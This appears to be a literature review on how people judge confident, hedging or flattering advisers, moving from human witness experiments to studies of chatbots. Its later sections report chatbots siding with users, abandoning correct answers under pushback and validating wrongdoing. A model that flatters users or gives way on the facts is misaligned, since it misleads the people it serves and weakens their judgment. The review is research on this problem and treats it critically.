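A lower score is better, so the calibrated adviser is the better forecaster. A student who counted which adviser came closer each time would have picked the worse forecaster without using confidence as a shortcut. But the confidence heuristic explains why students in the third experiment overestimated how often the confident adviser had picked the right direction. Counting cannot easily explain this, because both advisers had picked the same direction every time.

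### Confident witnesses who make mistakes

Other experiments seemed to contradict Price and Stone. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes how Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues had 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some uncertainty. In half of the versions, the witness turned out to be wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left a room. Students found the sure witness more credible than the unsure one when neither had made the error, but less credible when both had.

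In a second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness more at first. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, although only the confident witness had been sure. After that, participants found the unconfident witness more credible. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), which reports both experiments, concludes that people infer how well a witness's confidence matches the facts.

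MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later proposed an explanation for both sets of findings. Without other information, people assume that an adviser's confidence is a valid cue to accuracy, but they drop this assumption once they have evidence of how that adviser's confidence relates to accuracy. To do so, they have to learn that the adviser was wrong and connect the error with how sure the adviser had sounded. Otherwise, they continue to treat the adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

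### Free, missing and costly feedback

Sah and colleagues tested the first of these steps by controlling what people could learn about an adviser. In their first study, 184 participants, most of them students, guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess, they got advice from one fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, and could then revise their guess. They earned lottery tickets for accuracy. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, half the advisers always named the correct ten-pound range, and the others missed it by two to four ranges. Participants learned the true weight each time.

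With this free feedback, confidence made accurate advisers more credible and inaccurate advisers less credible. On a five-point scale, participants gave accurate advisers an average credibility of 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were not. Inaccurate advisers averaged 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were unsure.

The researchers also measured reliance by dividing how far participants moved toward the advice by how far they could have moved. For example, someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 171 has moved 21 of a possible 30 pounds, a score of 0.70. Participants moved 0.84 of the way toward the advice of accurate advisers and 0.54 of the way toward that of inaccurate ones, and the advisers' confidence made no significant difference.

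In the second study, 377 participants did a shorter version of the task. Some learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been, some never did, and some could pay to find out. The price was one lottery ticket, when a photograph could earn at most two. These are the average shares of the distance that participants moved toward the advice:

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
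|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The gap between confident and unconfident advisers was not significant when feedback was free. Without feedback, people could not tell good advisers from bad ones and followed the confident ones' advice almost completely.

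Participants who received no feedback rated confident, accurate advisers as less credible (3.54) than participants who had seen that the advice was right (4.41), but both groups followed the advice to about the same extent (0.89 and 0.84). A researcher using only a questionnaire would have concluded that people were cautious about unproven confidence.

When feedback cost a ticket, only 44% of participants ever bought any. They bought less about confident advisers, with 35% of those who had a confident adviser buying feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those who had an unconfident one. The confident advisers were no more accurate, but their confidence discouraged participants from buying the feedback that would have exposed the bad ones. Participants who never bought feedback moved their answers 83% of the way toward the advice of confident advisers and 42% toward that of unconfident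 ones. Those who bought feedback moved equally far toward both. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have differed from the others to begin with, but the researchers assigned the advisers' confidence at random.

Price and Stone's students also saw the outcomes and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students gave the outcomes less attention because they made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake. The overconfidence was also harder to spot, since Price and Stone's advisers differed in confidence by 15 percentage points and were equally accurate, whereas the worst adviser in the weight-guessing task was about 95% sure and wrong every time. People may therefore detect extreme overconfidence but miss moderate overconfidence, even when they see the results.

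### Confidence without a definite claim

People may also learn of an adviser's error without holding the adviser's confidence against them. In Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, 444 online participants chose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task that involved recognising emotions in photographs of faces. The partner's score would affect their chance of winning $50. Some participants read the candidates' own statements about how well they had done in a practice round. Others watched videos in which the candidates didn't mention the practice round, but the confident one stretched his arms over the chairs beside him and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly.

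At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of the readers chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of the viewers still chose the confident one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 201 people and an age-guessing task, most readers (64%) again ended up choosing the cautious candidate and most viewers (66%) the confident one.

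Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A low score disproves a candidate's claim to have beaten most people, but an expansive posture doesn't imply any particular score. To test this, they showed another 536 participants videos of two men tapping at a tablet, one nodding briskly and the other hesitating. Some participants believed that the men were doing the practice round, and others that they were rating products online. After the poor scores came out, the first group split almost evenly, with 53% choosing the hesitant man, while 63% of the second group stayed with the confident one. Both groups saw the same behaviour, so their choices differed because only the first could connect it with the scores.

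A written answer can't convey confidence through posture, but it can also sound assured without making a claim precise enough to be disproved. An adviser who writes "there is a 95% chance that you qualify" runs a greater risk of being shown wrong than one who discusses the rules confidently without committing to an answer.

First impressions also have more influence when advice is vague. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) studied how people's opinions of financial advisers change as they receive more advice. Almost two-thirds of participants made choices consistent with treating unclear advice as confirmation of their existing opinion of the adviser. First impressions also affected how much participants would pay for advice. Someone who starts with a good opinion of an adviser may therefore count an ambiguous answer as another success, which strengthens an opinion that the answer should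 have corrected.

### When confidence is a reasonable guide

Not everyone prefers the most confident adviser, even before any error comes to light. In *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, an expert witness was most credible when moderately confident. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is highly certain. Price and Stone, by contrast, had found that students who enjoy effortful thinking liked the overconfident adviser more. The findings may differ because people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily question their first impressions. In a thesis on eyewitnesses, Lebensfeld found that people discount highly confident witnesses more when they know the witness had a poor view.

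These listeners are in effect asking whether the adviser could be as sure as they sound, which depends heavily on whether advisers in that line of work find out when they are wrong. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence effectively, but that everyday feedback is usually patchy, late and biased. Police officers, for example, become more confident with experience that they can detect lies, though they seldom learn for certain who was lying. By contrast, the organisers of a three-year forecasting tournament could score predictions about world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that the forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. A layperson who knew nothing about the events could reasonably have preferred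 the surer of two such forecasters.

Confidence can also become a less reliable cue to accuracy over the course of a single case. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that an eyewitness's confidence is a good indicator of accuracy when police record it at a first, properly run line-up, in which the suspect stands among people known to be innocent. It is a much weaker indicator later. If an officer tells a hesitant witness that they picked the right person, the witness may be certain by the time of the trial without remembering the crime any better, and the jury sees only that certainty. In DNA exoneration cases, witnesses had confidently identified innocent people in court.

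Advisers who profit from being believed also have a reason to sound surer than they are. Sah and colleagues note that earlier experiments, in which confidence was often a fair guide, paid advisers when the listener got the right answer. Many professional advisers, however, earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is right. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a similar problem in politics, where candidates competing for votes can enter an "arms race" in which each tries to appear more confident than the rest. As more of them exaggerate, confidence becomes a worse guide to competence, but nothing prompts voters to stop relying on it if they never see the candidates' claims clearly tested.

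## Experiments that vary how fluent, long or confident a chatbot is

Researchers can study the same cues in chatbots by showing people one answer in several styles. *Chatbots language design* (2021) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers wrote pairs of replies to tourists' questions, giving the same information in different registers, the styles of language people use in different situations. Participants believed a chatbot had written all the replies and rated them for appropriateness, credibility and overall experience. The paper concludes that a suitable register is important to how good a chatbot seems. In the experiment McVerry describes, a conversational style likewise made false health claims more credible.

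The tourist study could not show whether a good style hides mistakes, because both replies in a pair gave the same information. Testing that requires varying accuracy as well. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) did so with 419 participants, using genuine content and content with minor or major hallucinations, with and without a warning about possible inaccuracies. Researchers can easily add a warning without changing the answer, but length and confidence are harder to isolate, because a model that has to sound unsure may also invent reasons for doubt.

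### What a model knows and what its users think it knows

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and researchers can use the probability of the option it picks as a measure of its internal confidence. Users normally see only the model's words, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the confidence expressed in those words often doesn't match the model's internal confidence.

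Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge from its wording alone whether an answer is right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, each answered 350 exam questions in subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with one model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They judged the answers one at a time and never compared two systems. Most participants lacked the knowledge to catch errors on the exam questions. Some may have known the trivia answers, but the researchers told them not to look anything up.

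The researchers used two measures. The first is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a participant is 95% sure of 20 answers, of which 11 are right, and 65% sure of another 20, of which 10 are right. The gap is 40 percentage points for the first group and 15 for the second, so the calibration error is 27.5 points, or 0.275.

The second measure, discrimination, is how well someone's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To calculate it, the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and found the share of pairs in which the right answer had received the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

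Someone can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A layperson deciding which answers to believe needs discrimination most.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. Their confidence was much worse calibrated than the models' internal confidence, and on the exam questions it was mostly too high. They were also much worse at discrimination:

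| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model's internal confidence | Discrimination by participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia questions | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The choice of questions may explain some of the participants' overconfidence. The researchers spread the questions roughly evenly over the levels of model confidence, so the models were unsure about many of them and got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected a chatbot to do as well as it usually does would have overestimated it. But this does not explain why they could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

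Participants who thought they knew a subject did no better. Among those who saw GPT-3.5's answers, people who expected to score above 50% on a topic had a discrimination of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had a calibration error of about 0.29.

### Longer explanations and surer wording

For a second experiment, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest type gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Each participant saw only one version of any answer.

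Participants thought an answer was more likely to be right when its wording was more confident. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The result on wording fits an earlier finding by Hosking and colleagues (2024) that people judge assertive answers to be more factual.

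The versions differed in content as well as style. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly picked velocity. But in the long version written to sound unsure, the model added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible once they are stuck together. A reader could have doubted the answer because of this false reason rather than the unsure tone. A long explanation also contains more argument than a short one, so participants may have been responding to the reasons rather than the number of words. In either case, they became more confident without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

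Participants never saw a long and a short version of the same answer together, so the experiment cannot show which they would have chosen.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary explanations don't show a model's uncertainty. Preference training may favour detailed, convincing explanations. After giving an answer, a model may also generate the text that best fits it, which tends to sound assertive.

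The researchers then asked whether people would judge better if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed the second experiment rather than running a new one, dividing internal confidence into low, medium and high and keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match. When the model's confidence was low, for example, they kept ratings of explanations that began with "I am not sure" and dropped those that began with "I am sure". In the ratings they kept, calibration was substantially better than with ordinary explanations, and discrimination improved for all three models.

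This result is simulated, because no participant had used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Participants had seen sure and unsure wording on answers of every kind, so they could not learn that the wording was informative. A system with consistently matched wording might help people more, once they had learned to rely on its unsure wording.

Matching the wording improved participants' judgments about the model but not their own answers, because people who suspected that an answer was wrong still did not know the right one. On the exam questions, participants gave the model's answer as their own 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Outside an experiment, a layperson who suspected an error could ask someone else, which could make an honest "I am not sure" more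 useful than it was here.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI system hedges, or weakens a claim with words such as "I think" or "probably", on the right answers, the wrong answers or both. They used a puzzle in which a person, the Helper, sees a pattern of four blocks and describes the pieces needed to build it. An AI system, the Worker, picks them from a set of 24 similar-looking pieces. The Helper cannot see this set, so an instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" may fit two of the pieces.

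The 210 participants read recorded exchanges between human Helpers and GPT-4.1, which played the Worker. They took the Helper's point of view and judged how likely the Worker was to have picked the right piece, how confident the Worker sounded, and whether they would accept the move. Participants who rejected a move could undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw only one version of the Worker, so again nobody compared two systems. The Worker was right on only about 36% of the moves.

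The researchers kept the moves the same and created five versions by changing what participants could read or see:

| What participants saw | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| The message, the description and well-placed hedges | 59 | 74% | 36% |
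| The message, the description and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 57 | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the Worker's board | 83 | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, participants accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. They had little chance of doing better, because the Worker's messages were often vague and sometimes just repeated the Helper's instruction. A precise description let them catch mistakes without special knowledge, by comparing it with what the Helper had asked for. On the exam questions, by contrast, participants could read the whole answer and still not know whether it was right. The description also changed what participants believed without changing how confident they thought the Worker sounded.

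The researchers placed the good hedges using the correct answers, which no real system would have. They hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. This reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 percentage points, and participants then judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board.

In a rough calculation for 100 moves, of which 36 are right, participants who saw only the original message would accept about 28 right moves and 50 wrong ones. With the description and well-placed hedges, they would accept about 27 right moves and 23 wrong ones. The description and hedges together would therefore prevent more than half of the mistakes, but participants would reject one or two more right moves.

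The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty used the same wording but worked much less well. They appeared on 42 moves, 13 of which were right. Participants accepted these right moves only 49% of the time, compared with 87% for participants who saw them with a description but no hedge. This comparison rests on a small number of moves, and the researchers treat it as descriptive. Over all moves, adding these hedges to the description would lose about seven right moves in 100 and prevent about four wrong ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. There was clear evidence that participants told right moves from wrong ones less well with these hedges than with the well-placed ones.

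Missing hedges may also mislead people. Participants accepted a wrong move 62% of the time when the model failed to hedge on it, compared with 56% when they had the description and saw no hedges anywhere. This small difference could be chance, but it is consistent with people taking the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

Participants thought the Worker sounded almost equally unsure in both hedged versions, which means they noticed the hedges and responded to them. However, they could not tell whether a particular hedge was justified. The experiment is also limited because participants reported what they would do instead of playing the game, and because the Worker was wrong almost two-thirds of the time, making it much less reliable than most chatbots that people ask for advice. With a more accurate system, a larger share of misplaced hedges would fall on right answers, so poor placement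 would do more harm.

### Whether a model knows when to hedge

The model's hedges failed because they depended on a poor measure of its uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to divide its belief among all the available pieces, then calculated the entropy of the result, a measure of how spread out the belief is. Entropy is zero when all the belief is on one piece and about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) when it is split evenly among four. They added a hedge whenever entropy was above 1.34, slightly less than the value for that four-way split.

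Of the moves with such a hedge, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the moves. Hedges placed at random would therefore have flagged wrong moves almost as accurately.

GPT-4.1 was well calibrated on average. Over a larger set of 554 moves, its stated confidence in the piece it picked averaged 55%, and it was right 53% of the time. But its discrimination was only 0.65, and on the moves used in the experiment with participants it was 0.5, no better than guessing. Like the forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, the model had about the right confidence overall, but its confidence did not show which picks were wrong. Its word-level probabilities, the kind that Steyvers and colleagues used for the exam questions, were no more helpful, averaging 97% on the same 554 moves.

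This difference may explain why hedging looks more promising in one study than in the other. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models' internal confidence had a discrimination of about 0.75 or higher, so wording that matched it gave participants useful information. In the puzzle, GPT-4.1's uncertainty provided little useful information, so hedges based on it could not help participants much.

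Models' uncertainty also seems to rise with some sources of error more than others. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with increasingly vague instructions, and all three became less accurate and more uncertain. When the researchers instead put more lookalike pieces on the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models tended to settle on a single lookalike with almost as much certainty as before. A chatbot that confuses two medicines with similar names could be just as certain, so even wording that reflected its uncertainty would not warn the reader.

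The models seldom told the Helper when they were uncertain. When they worked from images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%. All three used generic hedges less than 1% of the time. In this task, therefore, a user could learn little from how sure the system sounded.

### Other ways of showing uncertainty

Hedging tends to make people more cautious in general. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people had less confidence in answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure" and accepted them less often. This caution helps only if it leads people to reject more wrong answers than right ones. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the same experiment, and one by Xu and colleagues, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty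 can raise trust, satisfaction and accuracy. The puzzle experiment found much weaker benefits when the hedges were unreliable.

A system can also mark the uncertain parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared marks at three levels of detail. The most detailed marks, applied to individual tokens (words or parts of words), led participants to agree with the AI system more often but apparently did not help them detect its errors. Marks on the answer as a whole made participants less confident in their own final answers.

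The third type, which the paper calls relation-level uncertainty, also lowered participants' confidence in their own answers. It led them to click fewer links and make fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI system and its uncertainty information. Sah and colleagues had found that people were less likely to pay for feedback on a confident adviser, but here a display of doubt also discouraged checking, perhaps because participants felt that the system had already checked for them. Displaying uncertainty may give people more trust in a system than the accuracy of its answers justifies.

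An AI system's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports an experiment in which overconfident people who were less confident than the system became worse calibrated as they aligned with it, while those who were more confident than the system could become better calibrated. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time but feels 70% sure. If they work with a system that expresses 90% confidence and their own confidence rises to 80%, they become more overconfident. If the system expresses 60% confidence and they move toward it, their calibration improves.

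In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants judged 40 claims with the help of AI advice and ranked several rhetorical styles for that advice. They did not prefer an authoritative style called "Oracle" to more contemplative ones. This is one of the few experiments in which people compared styles directly, though the styles they prefer may not be the ones that persuade them.

A visible record of accuracy may weaken the influence of expressed confidence. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed its predictions, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. Sah and colleagues similarly found that human advisers' confidence had little effect on people who received free feedback. The participants who judged answers to exam questions had no such record.

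## Experiments on agreement, warmth and flattery

An answer's length and confident phrasing are the same for every reader, but whether it agrees with a reader depends on what that reader already thinks. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) gave the first large demonstration that people can prefer answers that agree with them over true ones.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to take the user's side. They judged an argument more favourably if the user claimed to like it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

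To see whether people's preferences encourage this behaviour, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection in which crowd-workers (people who do small paid tasks online) had picked the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. Each feature counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they did not differ. A statistical model gave every feature a weight, multiplied the weights by these scores and added up the results to get a total, s. The chance that a crowd-worker preferred answer A was then:

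P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

If two answers differ in only one feature, and that feature has a weight of 0.24, the answer that has it should be chosen 56% of the time. No single feature had much more influence than that. Together, the features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that the researchers had held back. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

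The crowd-workers therefore rewarded both agreement and truth. To see what happens when the two conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, crowd-workers compared two replies to a user who believed it. One corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed persuasively. The researchers had a model write 4,096 agreeing replies and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Crowd-workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

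These crowd-workers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, and they could not look anything up. Their wrong choices show that persuasive writing can make a falsehood look true to a layperson, which is different from wanting to hear one's own opinion confirmed. The reward model behind Claude 2 made similar mistakes. It scored the agreeing reply above a correction with an explanation on 45% of the hardest misconceptions, and above a correction without one on 95% of all the misconceptions.

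### Agreement with users who are right

A preference for agreement does no harm when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore re-examined HH-RLHF, taking into account whether the user's claim was true. They also examined Chatbot Arena, which holds votes by visitors to a public website who compare answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment, which holds choices by people in five countries.

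A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. It also judged whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 answers, its verdict on whether the agreement was inappropriate matched that of most human graders 92% of the time. This is how the preferred answers compared with the others:

| Collection | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
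|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Part of this modest advantage came from cases in which the user was right. When the user made a valid factual claim, the preferred answer was more agreeable about 14 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

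Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. Their figures for Chatbot Arena fit this conclusion less well. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Arena gap was almost as large (19.6 points) for contested moral claims, so Arena voters may like agreement on personal matters whether or not they are right. It was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) as for low-stakes ones (7.8 points), whereas in HH-RLHF it was smaller for high-stakes claims.

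One possible reason is that Arena voters judge answers to questions they asked for their own purposes, while the HH-RLHF crowd-workers only pretended to be the user. The collections also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so this comparison cannot show whether that is the reason.

### Approval and disapproval of the user's conduct

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments about personal conflicts that went beyond votes to measure people's trust in a chatbot and its influence on their judgment.

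In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a version rewritten to say they were at fault. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

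Each participant encountered only one attitude. The table shows how the average response to the approving version differed from the response to the disapproving one:

| What participants reported | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its moral character | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
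| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |

In the live conversations, the 9% difference in rated quality was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect on what participants believed about their own conduct was much larger. Participants apparently did not notice the chatbot's bias, since those who spoke to the approving version called it objective or fair about as often as those who spoke to the disapproving version.

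The journal version, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) under the same title, added an experiment with 801 people, bringing the total to 2,405. Half of the new participants believed a person had written the reply. They rated it higher and trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI system, but approval influenced both groups' judgments of the conflict similarly. Across the three experiments, approval raised quality ratings by 9% to 15%.

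These experiments compared approval with disapproval, and no participant received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore mean that people rated a chatbot higher for telling them they were right, or lower for telling them they were wrong. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to know how people rate an ordinary chatbot and whether making it more flattering raises its ratings.

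### Four versions of one chatbot

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The default version, an ordinary chatbot, had no instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and to remain respectful. The mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons why the user might be right and criticised only gently. The strongly sycophantic version agreed even at the expense of the facts and gave way whenever the user pushed back.

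The researchers first ran all four through standard tests. On ordinary exam-style questions, they were equally good. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, and the researchers recorded how often the chatbot's final answer was still right. They also measured how the versions responded to people describing personal situations:

| Version | Right on exam-style questions | Right after pressure from the user | Replies that validated the user | Replies that accepted the user's framing |
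|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 50% | 20% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 78% | 50% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 94% | 59% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 94% | 72% |

The choice of version would have made little difference to accuracy for a user who never disagreed with the chatbot, but a user who insisted on a mistake would have been far better off with the objective version. Agreement from the strongly sycophantic version was almost no evidence that the user was right, because it agreed with nearly anyone who argued long enough. It resembled the follower in Goldman's example who believes whatever the guru believes.

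Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three political proposals, each with one version of the chatbot. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version.

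Adjusted for differences between participants, the objective version's scores were 0.78 points below the default's on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. All three gaps were statistically significant. The objective version also scored significantly below both sycophantic versions on respect and satisfaction.

However, participants rated the strongly sycophantic version about the same as the default. The adjusted figures imply that it scored 0.03 points higher on respect and 0.12 points lower on satisfaction. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a real difference of perhaps a quarter of a point, but that would still be much smaller than the drop in ratings caused by the objective version's behaviour.

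Participants changed their rating of a proposal in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the objective and default versions. But they became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default. Some loss of confidence may be healthy on a question with good arguments on both sides, though it may also be part of what participants disliked.

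In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Those who worked with the objective version added about 15 words on average, while those who worked with the other versions added 7 to 9. An automated grader scored the final emails about equally, whichever version had given the feedback. The emails were simple, so the results may not apply to harder work in which honest criticism matters more.

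Naveed and Fain call their main result an accuracy–approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The political proposals had no correct answers, so participants could not have rated the objective version lower for being correct. Participants also had no record of its accuracy that might have made up for the disagreement. The experiment shows that the instructions that protected accuracy on one task lowered ratings on the other.

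### When flattery lowers ratings

Flattery can even reduce trust when replies are more finely graded. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to people in conflicts at work or in private life. The replies had five levels: critical (questioning the person's view), neutral (taking no side), affirmative (giving limited, polite support), sycophantic (praising the person and taking their side) and "hyper-sycophantic" (glorifying their view).

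The researchers kept valid answers from 501 people who rated replies to private conflicts and 502 who rated replies to conflicts at work. Trust and perceived competence were higher for the neutral or affirmative reply than for the critical one, but fell for the two most flattering kinds. The fall was steepest for conflicts at work and for disagreements about tasks. Warmth ratings also peaked at moderate support in most cases, but in private conflicts about relationships they rose again for the most effusive replies, perhaps because people took these replies as emotional support.

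Flattery may have been easier to notice in this experiment than in real use. Participants read a series of replies, so they could compare a gushing one with plainer ones. They also answered six questions about flattery, including whether the assistant was "just telling me what I wanted to hear", which may have made them suspicious. Naveed and Fain's participants talked to a single version and answered no such questions, which may be why strong sycophancy didn't lower its ratings. Yu and Rau cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions, even though those people did not clearly recognise the excessive agreement.

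A larger experiment, which did not draw attention to flattery in this way, found that extra flattery lowered ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing an investment, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then talked to a default chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or went straight to the decision.

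The default chatbot was already biased toward the user, being 29 percentage points more likely to bring up an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 59 points. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the default. There was also weak evidence, from a question with real consequences, that they were less willing to use it again.

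Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation users like best. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found that their default chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average one, so the result is relevant to other chatbots too.

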